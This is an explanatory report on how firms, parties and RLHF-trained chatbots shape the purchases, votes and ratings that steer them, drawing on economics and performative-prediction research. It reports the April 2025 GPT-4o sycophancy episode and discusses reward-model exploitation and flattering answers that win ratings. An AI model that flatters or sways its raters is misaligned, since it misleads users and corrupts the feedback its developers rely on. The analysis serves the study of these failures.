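# Markets, Elections and AI Training as Shapers of the Judgments That Steer Them

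## Purchases, votes and ratings as signals that steer a system

Firms, political parties and many AI systems adjust what they do according to how people judge what they have done. Customers choose whether to buy, citizens vote, and people rate a chatbot's answers, which its developers then train it to improve on by producing answers that rate higher. A judgment used in this way is a signal, and the system that responds to it is an optimizer, because competition, elections or training keep adjusting the system toward a better score. An optimizer can often influence its signal as well as respond to it. Firms advertise, parties campaign, and a well-phrased answer can sway the person who rates it. Economists call a preference endogenous when the system meant to satisfy it has helped to cause it.

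A soft-drink company uses this year's sales to decide how much cola to bottle next year, but some of this year's buyers bought the cola because they had seen the company's advertisements. Similarly, a party that has cut income tax will face the voters on its record, and it spends the years before the election arguing that taxes were too high. By polling day, some voters approve of the cuts because the party persuaded them, and their votes count the same as any others.

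On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early diagnosis. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scores used in training, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began to withdraw it on April 28. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows how directly user approval can feed into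 what a model does, though it cannot settle how much the clicks contributed, because several changes went in at once.

### How purchases and votes steer

Purchases steer a market through profit. Firms that make what people will pay for can expand, while others lose money until they change or close. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises wrote in a 1922 book that "the lord of production is the consumer" and that capitalist society is a democracy in which every penny is a ballot paper. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* traces the comparison back to the American economist Frank Fetter's 1905 textbook and forward to William Harold Hutt, who gave the idea its lasting name, consumers' sovereignty, in *Economists and the Public* (1936).

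In the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, Rothenberg distinguishes two meanings of the term. As a description, it means that production in a market responds to what consumers want. As a norm, it means that an economy should be judged by how well it fulfils those wants. The norm does not require a free market, since a central authority could also satisfy it by using questionnaires to discover people's preferences and directing resources accordingly.

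People can also easily mistake which judgment steers a system. Rothenberg's example is the television viewer who believes that choosing a programme is a vote for it. The sponsor pays for the programme to sell a product, so it responds to sales, and the viewer's choice matters only to the extent that viewing is correlated with buying.

Votes steer a system less precisely than purchases do. An election decides who governs, and a party that keeps losing has a strong reason to change its programme. But a voter chooses one whole bundle of positions every few years, while a shopper decides about bread and shoes separately and can change brands the next week. Mises saw consumers' ability to revoke their mandate at once as an advantage of the market. Lionel Robbins, a friend of Hutt's at the London School of Economics, likened market bidding to "a continuous election with proportional representation".

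Votes are distributed equally, one to each citizen, while purchases count in proportion to the money spent. Hutt later wanted elections to work more like markets in this respect. Desmarais-Tremblay reports that, when discussing South Africa's transition to a more democratic regime, Hutt proposed weighting votes by income or taxes paid, in order to counter the effects of enfranchising black citizens.

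The political counterpart of consumer sovereignty is democratic responsiveness, the idea that what a government does should follow what its citizens want, and that elections keep it doing so. This too is both a description and a norm. As a description, it holds to the extent that parties adopt popular positions or lose office. As a norm, it explains why a winning party can claim a right to carry out its programme, as well as having the power to do so.

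### How ratings steer: reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This makes it fluent, but predicting a web page is a different task from answering a question well, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead relies on people to compare answers, which is easier than specifying what makes an answer good.

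The modern version of the method began with games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of these judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, with labelers choosing the best of four outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest full account for a general assistant, describing how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3.

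OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model would at least attempt what a user asked.

**Comparing outputs.** For each of about 33,000 further prompts, labelers ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, usually answers written by the model itself. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

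**Fitting the reward model.** The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers have meaning only through their differences, by a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and that resembles the Elo rating of chess players:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

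Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, by minimizing −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler chose. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer a one-point lead, and 1.31 if it gave the rejected answer that lead, in which case the correction is larger.

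**Optimizing against the reward model.** Now the people step out of the loop. The language model answers about 31,000 prompts for which there are no human labels at all, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring answers more probable. With a brake added, the training maximizes

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the model from which training started. An answer that has become far more probable than it was at the start costs points, and β sets how many. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model is only an estimate. Optimize against it too hard, and the language model drifts toward answers that score well by exploiting its errors.

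**Collecting new ratings.** As the language model improves, its answers become less like those people rated to train the reward model, and the reward model's scores become least reliable for the answers it scores highest. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual remedy, in which people rate the improved model's outputs, the reward model is retrained on those ratings, and the language model is optimized again. The InstructGPT team did this only in part, since most of its comparisons came from models trained by imitation. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Anthropic's early assistant and of LLaMA 2 typically repeated the cycle of rating and retraining weekly, with crowdworkers rating each new model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that crowdworkers clearly preferred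 models trained this way to models trained on a fixed set of ratings.

The method works, judged again by labelers' approval. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 contractors. But it would not detect an answer that wins over almost any reader for a bad reason, which takes a check that doesn't depend on approval. The InstructGPT team ran some checks of this kind. On tasks where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text, the trained models made things up 21% of the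 time, against 41% for GPT-3.

The judgments are noisy. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues also say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, not to human values in any broader sense.

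Since then the sources of ratings have multiplied. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows ChatGPT giving users two answers to compare side by side, and the single thumbs-up or thumbs-down that many products use. Some developers have replaced some human ratings with ratings from other language models. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, attribute this to the cost of trained annotators and the models' growing agreement with human judges.

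### The independence assumption

The usual argument that following sales, votes or ratings serves people assumes that people form their judgments independently of the system they are judging. Defenders of the argument seldom state this premise, which this report calls the independence assumption. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room comfortable only if its thermometer is well away from the radiator. If the two are side by side, the thermometer is still accurate and the heating still responds to it, but the reading is a poor guide to the temperature in the rest of the room.

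Economic theories make this assumption when they take consumers' wants as given. Rothenberg tests it on advertising by picturing what the consumer wants as a target and what the consumer buys as an arrow. Advertising that informs people moves the arrow closer to the target, which strengthens consumer sovereignty, while advertising that persuades them moves the target. If persuasion is widespread, he argues, there is little reason to organize production around satisfying wants precisely, because it might be more efficient to make whatever is cheap and convince people that it is what they wanted. He also thinks the line between informing and persuading hardly exists in practice, and his best evidence is the repetition of brand names. John Kenneth Galbraith turned this kind of doubt into a general criticism of affluent economies, to which Friedrich Hayek replied.

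Hutt knew that other people and groups shape tastes, sometimes deliberately, and he doubted that what he called persuasive advertisement was socially useful. His defence of consumers' sovereignty still holds up fairly well, because it did not rest mainly on satisfaction. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare or efficiency and was concerned with who should hold power in a free society. A person can believe that shoppers should hold that power even if advertisers influence them, just as a person can believe in elections while disliking campaigns. The influence on tastes does more damage to the other defence, that firms should follow sales because sales show what will make people better off.

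Hardly anyone believes that citizens make up their minds first and then pick the party nearest to them, as the strict form of the assumption requires for votes, and hardly anyone would want them to. Arguing for positions is part of a party's job, and voters who never heard a party's case would know less about what they were choosing. With votes, informing people is especially hard to separate from changing their values, since a few sentences of a speech on taxes may both inform a voter about the budget and change what the voter thinks is fair.

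In the mathematics of RLHF, the judge's standards are fixed. Christiano and colleagues model a person's choices as the product of an underlying reward function, which the reward model tries to recover. They allow for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but they include no term for outputs that change the person's standards. Some experiments also fix the standards in practice. In one of their tests, a program replaced the human and always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the agent could not alter the standard. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise uses a large reward model in place of human labelers. Such experiments can show how a model exploits errors in the estimate of a judge's standards, but not how it might change those standards.

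In practice, raters' preferences change. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among the field's unexamined assumptions that a reward model remains a usable target when preferences shift, and it points out that labeling many examples in a row can itself shift a person's preferences. Such drift violates independence when the model's outputs or the developer cause it. A rater who grows tired, or whose taste follows fashion, gives an unstable signal but is still independent of the model. Developers influence raters routinely and openly. The InstructGPT team screened and trained its labelers, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also told them to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The ratings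 therefore partly reflected OpenAI's own judgment.

Ratings also differ from purchases and votes because a chatbot's answer is both the product and the case for it, whereas a cola is separate from its advertisement and a tax cut is separate from the speech in its favor. A confident, wrong answer can therefore mislead the person rating it. Flattery, however, can earn a thumbs-up without changing anyone's preferences. Users who liked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o may have liked flattery all along. In that case, the preferences behind their ratings were independent of the model, but the ratings were still a poor guide for training.

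Strictly speaking, the assumption that these signals are independent of the system they steer is false. But a signal that the system has influenced only slightly may be nearly as good as an independent one. The important question is how many purchases, votes and favorable ratings would be missing if the firm, party or model had not influenced people's judgment, and whether that number is similar in all three cases.

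## What it means for a system to shape its own signal, and how to measure it

People learn most of their wants from others, so counting the purchases, votes and ratings that a system has produced for itself requires separating its influence from that of parents, friends, schools and everything else that shapes a person's judgment.

### Two senses of endogenous preference

*Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) collects evidence that markets, firms and other economic institutions help form people's tastes and values. They do this by framing choices, offering outside rewards that can crowd out inner motives, affecting which social norms survive, setting the tasks people do all day, and changing how parents and schools bring up children. Bowles traces economists' habit of taking wants as given to Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century asked his readers to picture men who had sprung from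 the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to one another.

Some of Bowles's best evidence concerns work. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in raising their children. The effect of the job on personality remained when Kohn's team followed workers over time, which suggests that the pattern wasn't only due to independent people choosing independent jobs. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs, and found that those whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and politics. Bowles concedes that few of the five effects have evidence that would convince a confirmed skeptic. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*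 formalizes the idea with a model economy in which people's attitudes to risk depend on the market risks they have faced.

All of this is endogenous preference in a weak sense, where an institution shapes people's tastes whether or not it benefits. A sawmill that gives its workers monotonous jobs may make them more passive in the evenings, but that doesn't help it sell more planks.

In the strong sense, the system also benefits when the judgment it has influenced shifts in its favor. A cola company that advertises and then counts its sales is an example. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, sees the same possibility in AI, where a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow".

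When a system gains from influencing the judgments that steer it, that gain gives the influence a direction. A town's taste in food comes from its climate, its harbor and its family cooking, none of which gains when one restaurant outsells another. But a restaurant buys posters that praise its own food, so its later sales figures are skewed toward what it already serves.

Some cases are borderline. Bowles points out that an employer often cannot write hard work into a contract, so it has a reason to cultivate a work ethic, and long employment gives it the opportunity. His example is the paternalism of firms that offer jobs for life. Such a firm profits from the preference it instills, but through its workers' effort. It would fit the strong sense only if its success also depended on what the workers thought of it.

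*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "manipulation externality" for a shift in one agent's preferences that another agent strategically induces. A system can shape its own signal in the strong sense without strategy. A company that tries a hundred slogans and keeps the ones that sell may end up with one that makes people dissatisfied with their kitchens, even though nobody there intended it.

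### What people want, believe, judge and report

Bowles defines preferences as reasons for behavior, and they explain what people do only in combination with their beliefs and capacities. For example, he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain, believes aspirin relieves it, and believes the object in his hand is an aspirin. A seller could get him to take more by changing any of the three. The same holds for any purchase, vote or rating, so it helps to separate four things a system can change: what people want, what they believe, how well they judge quality, and what they report.

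*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of wants: momentary urges, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A snack advertisement aims at an urge. A party that tells farmers that people like them have always voted for it appeals to identity, which lasts longer than an urge and is harder for an opponent to change.

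**Beliefs** concern facts, such as whether a car is safe or whether a tax cut raised wages. Evidence can correct a false belief, but it can't correct a changed want in the same way.

People carry their ability to judge quality from one case to the next. A wine merchant may improve customers' judgment by running tasting classes, while a chatbot that writes every answer in the same assured tone could damage its users' judgment if they come to treat that tone as a sign of accuracy. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that people who label data for AI training may be influenced by their own use of AI models. If so, their standards have shifted before the rating session begins.

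What people report can change even when their opinions don't. A taxi driver who explains that he could lose his job over anything below five stars will collect five stars from passengers who thought the ride was ordinary. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A developer's choice between a thumbs-up button and a side-by-side comparison therefore affects the answers people give, if only slightly.

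According to Bowles, if an institution has changed a person's preferences and not just their behavior, the new preferences should also explain what the person does elsewhere. A coupon has changed only shoppers' behavior if they stop buying the coffee when it expires, but it has changed something about the shoppers themselves if they go on buying that brand at full price and order it on holiday.

The categories are cleaner than the cases.

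Few people enjoy their first olives. Suppose an olive importer hands out free samples for a month, and a year later many of the people who grimaced are regular customers. Their wants have changed, and perhaps their judgment has too, since they can now tell a good olive from a poor one. This is influence in the strong sense, because the importer caused the change and profits from it. If they had learned to like olives at their parents' table, they would enjoy them just as much, but it would have been influence in the weak sense. Bowles thinks people mostly pick up preferences as they pick up an accent, often without intending to, which makes it hard to say that the parents' way of passing on the taste was more respectable.

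Even a product that nobody had imagined before it went on sale, which looks like the clearest case of a seller creating a want, can serve wants that people already had. Nobody in 1970 was asking for a pocket-sized music player with headphones, but plenty of people liked music and found long train journeys dull. The player gave them a new means of enjoying music and relieving boredom. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, a practical goal changed while the layers around it stayed the same. Much of what the seller supplied was the belief that such a thing existed.

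A pharmacy truthfully advertises that its cheap painkiller contains the same ingredient at the same dose as the famous brand. The advertisement influences customers to switch, and the pharmacy gains. Yet their purchases now match what they want more closely than before, like the arrow that lands nearer the target in Rothenberg's comparison. But advertisers choose which truths to tell, so the pharmacy will not mention that the shop next door sells the painkiller for even less.

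A flattering but wrong answer can change several things at once. Say a user asks a chatbot whether a plan to open a café is sound, and the chatbot praises the plan and understates the rent. The user may give a thumbs-up because they believe the rent figure, or just because they like the praise, as may have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. After months of such answers, the user may come to expect praise and rate plain answers lower, which is a change in wants or in judgment. The developer can't tell from the click which of these happened.

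### The self-produced share

The four-way division describes what has changed. How much has changed requires a number. Let S₁ be the signal that a system actually receives, and S₀ the signal it would have received had it not influenced the people who give it. The self-produced share is

(S₁ − S₀) / S₁

Suppose a company sells 1,000 bicycles this year. It would have sold 940 without this year's advertising, and 740 if it had never advertised. The self-produced share of its sales is 60/1,000, or 6%, measured against the first case and 260/1,000, or 26%, against the second.

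The 60 sales are the marginal effect, which is what the latest round of influence adds. The 260 are the total effect, which also includes 200 sales that older campaigns produced through people who still remember them or formed a habit because of them. A finance director deciding whether to renew the campaign needs the 6%, while anyone who wants to know how far the sales figures reflect tastes the company did not help to form needs the 26%. Marketers usually divide by S₀ instead and report the result as lift, which here is 6.4% or 35%.

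The share depends on what S₀ leaves out, which should be only the influence on people's judgment. The product, the price and the policy should stay as they are. If the company makes a better bicycle and sales rise, the extra sales are a response to the bicycle and none of them are self-produced. S₀ must also specify what people would have known. If the seller of the novel music player had stayed silent and nobody had heard of it, S₀ would be zero and the share 100%, but only because people can't buy what they have never heard of. A more useful S₀ supposes that the same people had learned of the player from a neutral catalog. The share does not measure whether a judgment deserves to be followed, since the olives, the true advertisement and the false rent figure all raise it.

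For a company, a small self-produced share usually has small consequences, since it makes only a few more bicycles than it otherwise would have. In an election, a small share can change who wins, because there is a threshold for winning. Suppose a party wins by 51 to 49, and two of its 51 points come from voters whom its campaign won over from the other side. The self-produced share is 2/51, about 4%, and without it the party would have lost by 49 to 51. In a 60 to 40 election, a party could owe six points to its campaign, a share of 10%, and still have won without them by 54 to 46. Determining whether influence changed the outcome therefore requires the margin as well as the share.

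Under strong optimization, ratings can behave less like sales, where small distortions lead to small errors, and more like elections, where a small distortion can reverse the result. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the formula linking scores to choices, a reward model that fits these ratings exactly scores A higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Training that reached the maximum of the InstructGPT objective would multiply the odds of A against B by e^(0.04/β), or about 7.4 when β is 0.02. If two of A's 51 points came from phrasing that swayed raters without improving the answer, raters would otherwise have favored B by the same margin, and training would have divided A's odds by 7.4. Real training stops short of that maximum, and a reward model trained on noisy choices might miss such a small gap altogether. The example shows only that a low self-produced share does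 not guarantee a small effect on the model.

### What a holdout group can and cannot recover

S₁ is recorded, but S₀ has to be estimated because it describes what would have happened that year without the influence. The usual method is to use a holdout group, people whom the experimenter picks at random and keeps free of the influence. Because of the random selection, the group should resemble everyone else in every other respect, so a difference in purchases can be attributed to the advertising.

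Suppose the bicycle company has 20,000 potential customers and withholds this year's advertisements from half of them. It should sell about 500 bicycles to the 10,000 who see the advertisements and 470 to the other 10,000, which recovers the 6% effect. But this effect is hard to detect, because two identical groups of that size would typically differ by about 30 sales by chance, as much as the effect itself. To detect the difference four times out of five, the company would need about 80,000 people in each group.

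Even with enough people, the experiment recovers only the 6%. The held-out customers had already seen the company's earlier advertisements, so the 200 sales those advertisements produced appear in both groups and cancel out. Holding people out for longer helps, because memories fade and habits lapse. Facebook has kept a random group of its users free of advertisements for years, though these users still see advertising elsewhere. A short experiment can also overstate the effect of advertising. If an advertisement persuades people to buy a bicycle in May instead of August, a holdout that ends in June counts those purchases as extra sales.

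Comparisons with held-out customers can also understate an advertisement's effect because people talk to each other. A held-out customer may buy a bicycle because a neighbor saw the advertisement and recommended it. The 1950s studies that Bowles cites found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people change brands. Bowles reasonably takes this as a reason to look beyond advertising, but advertisements may have prompted some of those conversations.

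Competition also makes the self-produced share harder to measure. Suppose two soft-drink companies each sell 1,000 crates. If either one stops advertising, it loses 200 crates to the other, so a holdout experiment at either company gives a self-produced share of 20%. If both stop, each sells 950, so their advertising together accounts for only 100 crates out of 2,000, or 5%. The 20% is the gross effect of one company's advertising while its rival keeps advertising, and the 5% is the net effect of all the advertising on how much people drink. Adding up the results of the two companies' experiments would give 400 crates, four times the true net effect. The same gap arises between two political parties whose campaigns largely cancel out, since each would lose votes if it alone stopped campaigning.

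A count of sales also doesn't show which of the four things has changed. To find out, the experimenter could, for example, ask both groups what they know about the product, or give everyone the same accurate information and see whether the difference between the groups remains. If it disappears, the advertisement probably worked through beliefs.

How much a holdout can measure therefore depends on the signal. A party can randomize which doors its canvassers knock on, but it can't keep a random tenth of the country from hearing of it. An AI developer is in the best position of the three, at least when measuring the effect of a single answer. It can show raters the same content in a plain and a persuasive version, or give half of them an independent way to check the facts. If 80 of 100 raters approve an answer on reading it, and only 50 of a comparable hundred approve it after checking, the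 self-produced share of its approval is 30/80, or about 38%. This estimate leaves out any effect that months of talking to chatbots have had on both groups' standards.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

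Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the data come from a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace this population with a distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to each setting θ of the model the population that would result from using it. They measure a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the population that its use produces. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) puts this in causal terms by treating deployment as an intervention, so comparing the populations with and without the model is the same kind of comparison as S₁ with S₀.

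They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A bookshop example with invented numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The shop has two equally large groups of customers. Without a recommendation, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would buy a new thriller. The shop shows customers its forecast as a recommendation, and for every percentage point the forecast is above or below 50%, a customer's chance of buying rises or falls by 0.2 points.

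The shop forecasts 70% for the first group, and 74% buy. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% buy. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75%, and exactly 75% buy. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability: the model is the best one for the population it has produced, and further retraining would leave it unchanged. The forecast is now accurate, but the shop itself caused 5 of the 75 points. It couldn't detect this from its sales data, because a model that has shifted its population and then learned the result makes no more errors than one that never shifted anything.

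A shop that accounted for its own influence could reduce its squared error further. Its best forecast for the first group is 83%, although only 77% would then buy. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes customers' behavior more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this point the performative optimum, and it generally differs from the stable one.

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly the population reacts. Perdomo and colleagues call a population ε-sensitive if changing the model's settings shifts the distribution of people by at most ε times the size of the change; in the bookshop, ε is the fifth of a point. They prove that if ε is small enough and the error measure is suitably well behaved, repeated retraining converges on a stable point close to the optimum. Without those conditions, it may never converge.

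The theory concerns forecasts, which aim for accuracy, whereas firms, parties and chatbots seek approval. But the distinction between adapting to a population and changing it still applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the idea to general-purpose AI, where the objective a model trains on can shift as the model changes people's behavior. This usually happens between training rounds, but it can happen within a single round if the model keeps learning while people use it. The paper's prediction that the effect will intensify as adoption grows is plausible.

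### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn the idea into a measure of how much a particular firm can move people. Let z(u) be the data on person u at present, for instance the hours that u spends watching a certain kind of video, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the firm took action f, such as changing its recommendation algorithm. Then

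P = max over f of the average over u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

where dist is a chosen measure of how far apart two data points are and E averages over chance. In words, performative power is the largest average change per person that the firm could cause with any action open to it.

Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that moving an advertisement from second to first position on the page added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second-position average of 0.0233. As a self-produced share, this means about 17% of the clicks on the top advertisement occur because it is first rather than second. The calculation assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks, which fails when neighbors talk to each other.

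Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, in which a firm fits its model to people as they are, from steering, in which it chooses a model partly for the behavior it will cause. They prove that the advantage of steering over learning is at most a constant times the firm's performative power, P. A firm with little performative power therefore does almost as well by learning alone, much as a small farmer does best to accept the market price.

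Competition reduces this power. In one model, two firms that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none. A firm's power also shrinks as people's alternatives improve, and it is greatest for a monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each individual. If competing firms collude, their separate powers add up to a monopolist's. These results come from stylized models in which people respond rationally and at a known cost, so they are more reliable on the direction of each effect than on its size.

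Performative power and the self-produced share can differ because the share measures influence that has already happened, while P measures how much influence a firm could have from here. A company that became well known through old campaigns might have a high share and little power left. The bookshop shows the opposite pattern. Its recommendations raise purchases in the first group from 70% to 75% and lower them in the second from 30% to 25%, so total sales stay the same and the self-produced share is zero. But every customer's chance of buying has changed by five points, which a seller that counts only the total would miss. P includes these changes because it averages distances, so the increases and decreases don't cancel.

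Hardt and colleagues suggest using performative power to flag markets that deserve a closer look, but they stress that power differs from harm. To infer harm from power, an investigator has to choose a measure of distance that reflects what people lose, and argue for that choice.

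## Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Measuring how much a firm can influence people doesn't show what their purchases are then worth to them. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in a rich country some of those purchases may add nothing to anyone's welfare. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) sums up the book's theme as "private affluence, public squalor". Galbraith thought Americans kept treating more private output as urgent while their public services were short of money, and that economists gave them an excuse for doing so.

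The excuse was the theory of consumer demand, which Galbraith reduced to two propositions. The first is that wants do not become noticeably less urgent as people satisfy more of them, or at least that nobody can prove they do. The second is that wants come from the consumer's own personality, so an economist can take them as given and simply try to satisfy them. Galbraith thought the first proposition contradicted common sense, but he admitted that he couldn't refute it, since nobody can prove that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbor's new car. He therefore attacked the second, which is the independence assumption applied to purchases.

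### The argument of *The Affluent Society*

The argument has four steps:

1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that the extra goods satisfy.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it, and it cannot be urgent if the process that satisfies it also created it.
3. As a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them.
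4. So the fact that extra goods satisfy such wants does not justify producing them.

Galbraith called the third claim the dependence effect. He defended the second, which I will call the urgency premise, with a parable. Suppose demons attack a man every morning and give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Everyone should applaud the effort to supply him. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed the shirts or a way of getting rid of the demons. Galbraith accepts that a society can have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins. He objects only when supplying the goods keeps creating the wants.

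Galbraith thought production created wants in two ways. The passive way is emulation, as when one household buys a new car and its neighbors then want one. He drew on John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbors have from needs to feel superior to their neighbors. Keynes thought the second kind might be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's consumption. The active way is advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith put American advertising spending in 1956 at about $10 billion, growing by more than a billion a year, though he granted that not all of it went into creating wants.

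Advertising is influence in the strong sense, since the firm that pays for it profits. Emulation is a looser case, because producers as a group may gain from it even if nobody is trying to bring it about. Galbraith called both the dependence effect, which left his argument open to Hayek's reply.

Galbraith also argued that wants advertisers can shape must be weak, because a hungry man doesn't need to be told about food. That is true of hunger, which people feel. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and someone who has it may need a lot of persuading to take a pill he badly needs.

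Galbraith formally concludes only that "it can no longer be assumed" that welfare is greater when production is higher, and adds that it may be the same. Suppose each person in a village wants 80 things a year and gets them. Ten years later, the factories make 100 things per person, and advertisements and the example of neighbors have raised wants to 100. Output has grown by a quarter, yet the villagers satisfied all their wants in both years. Welfare has not changed if it depends on the gap between what people want and what they have, but it may have risen a lot if it depends on what the goods do for people. The extra 20 things might include a boiler that gives the whole family hot water.

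Galbraith claims only that a substantial part of demand in a rich country is contrived, and he does not conclude that extra output makes people worse off. He would need a separate argument to show that the money should go to public services such as schools and parks instead.

Galbraith goes further at the end of the chapter. People would not demand the contrived goods without the contrivance, so he writes that the utility of those goods "ex contrivance, is zero". If they make up the last slice of output, the marginal utility of output as a whole, without advertising and salesmanship, is also zero. This amounts to saying that the self-produced share of the last slice is 100%, whatever the share for the economy as a whole. Even if that is right, the goods may be worth something to the people who now want them, because the value of zero applies only without the advertising, which has already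 influenced these buyers.

### The revised sequence

In 1952 Galbraith argued that big unions and big government kept big business in balance. Skidelsky recounts that by *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith had dropped that idea and described an economy dominated by a few giant corporations. A corporation that commits large sums to a product years before it can go on sale cannot leave demand to chance. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* noted that advertising therefore serves to make demand reliable enough for the corporation to plan on.

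The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* describes how Galbraith reversed the usual account of firms and consumers. In what he called the accepted sequence, consumers' preferences come first. Firms offer products, sell what they can, discount the rest and study how to do better next time. In his revised sequence, a large firm starts with what its engineers can make, does some market research, decides what it likes, and then tries to win the public over.

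The revised sequence concerns who leads in a particular market, while the dependence effect concerns wants in general. A car maker could lead its customers without creating any new demand for cars, by persuading people who would have bought one anyway that it ought to have tail fins. Galbraith's example was General Motors, which made about half of America's cars. He wrote that its designs were the current fashion rather than a response to it.

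Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* notes that by 2005 General Motors' market share had fallen to less than half of what it was when Galbraith wrote. This is strong evidence against the idea that a giant firm can secure its own demand, but much weaker evidence against the dependence effect, because drivers were buying cars from other makers, which also advertised.

### Hayek: learned wants can matter

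Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and critic of central planning, replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He starts by agreeing with much of what Galbraith says. He thinks our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he argues that if only innate wants mattered, almost nothing in human culture would matter.

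Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before somebody had written one, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was not "original with myself". Schools try to give children a taste for poetry and even employ writers to help. The pupils would not demand poems if nobody had contrived the demand, so by Galbraith's formula the poems have no urgency.

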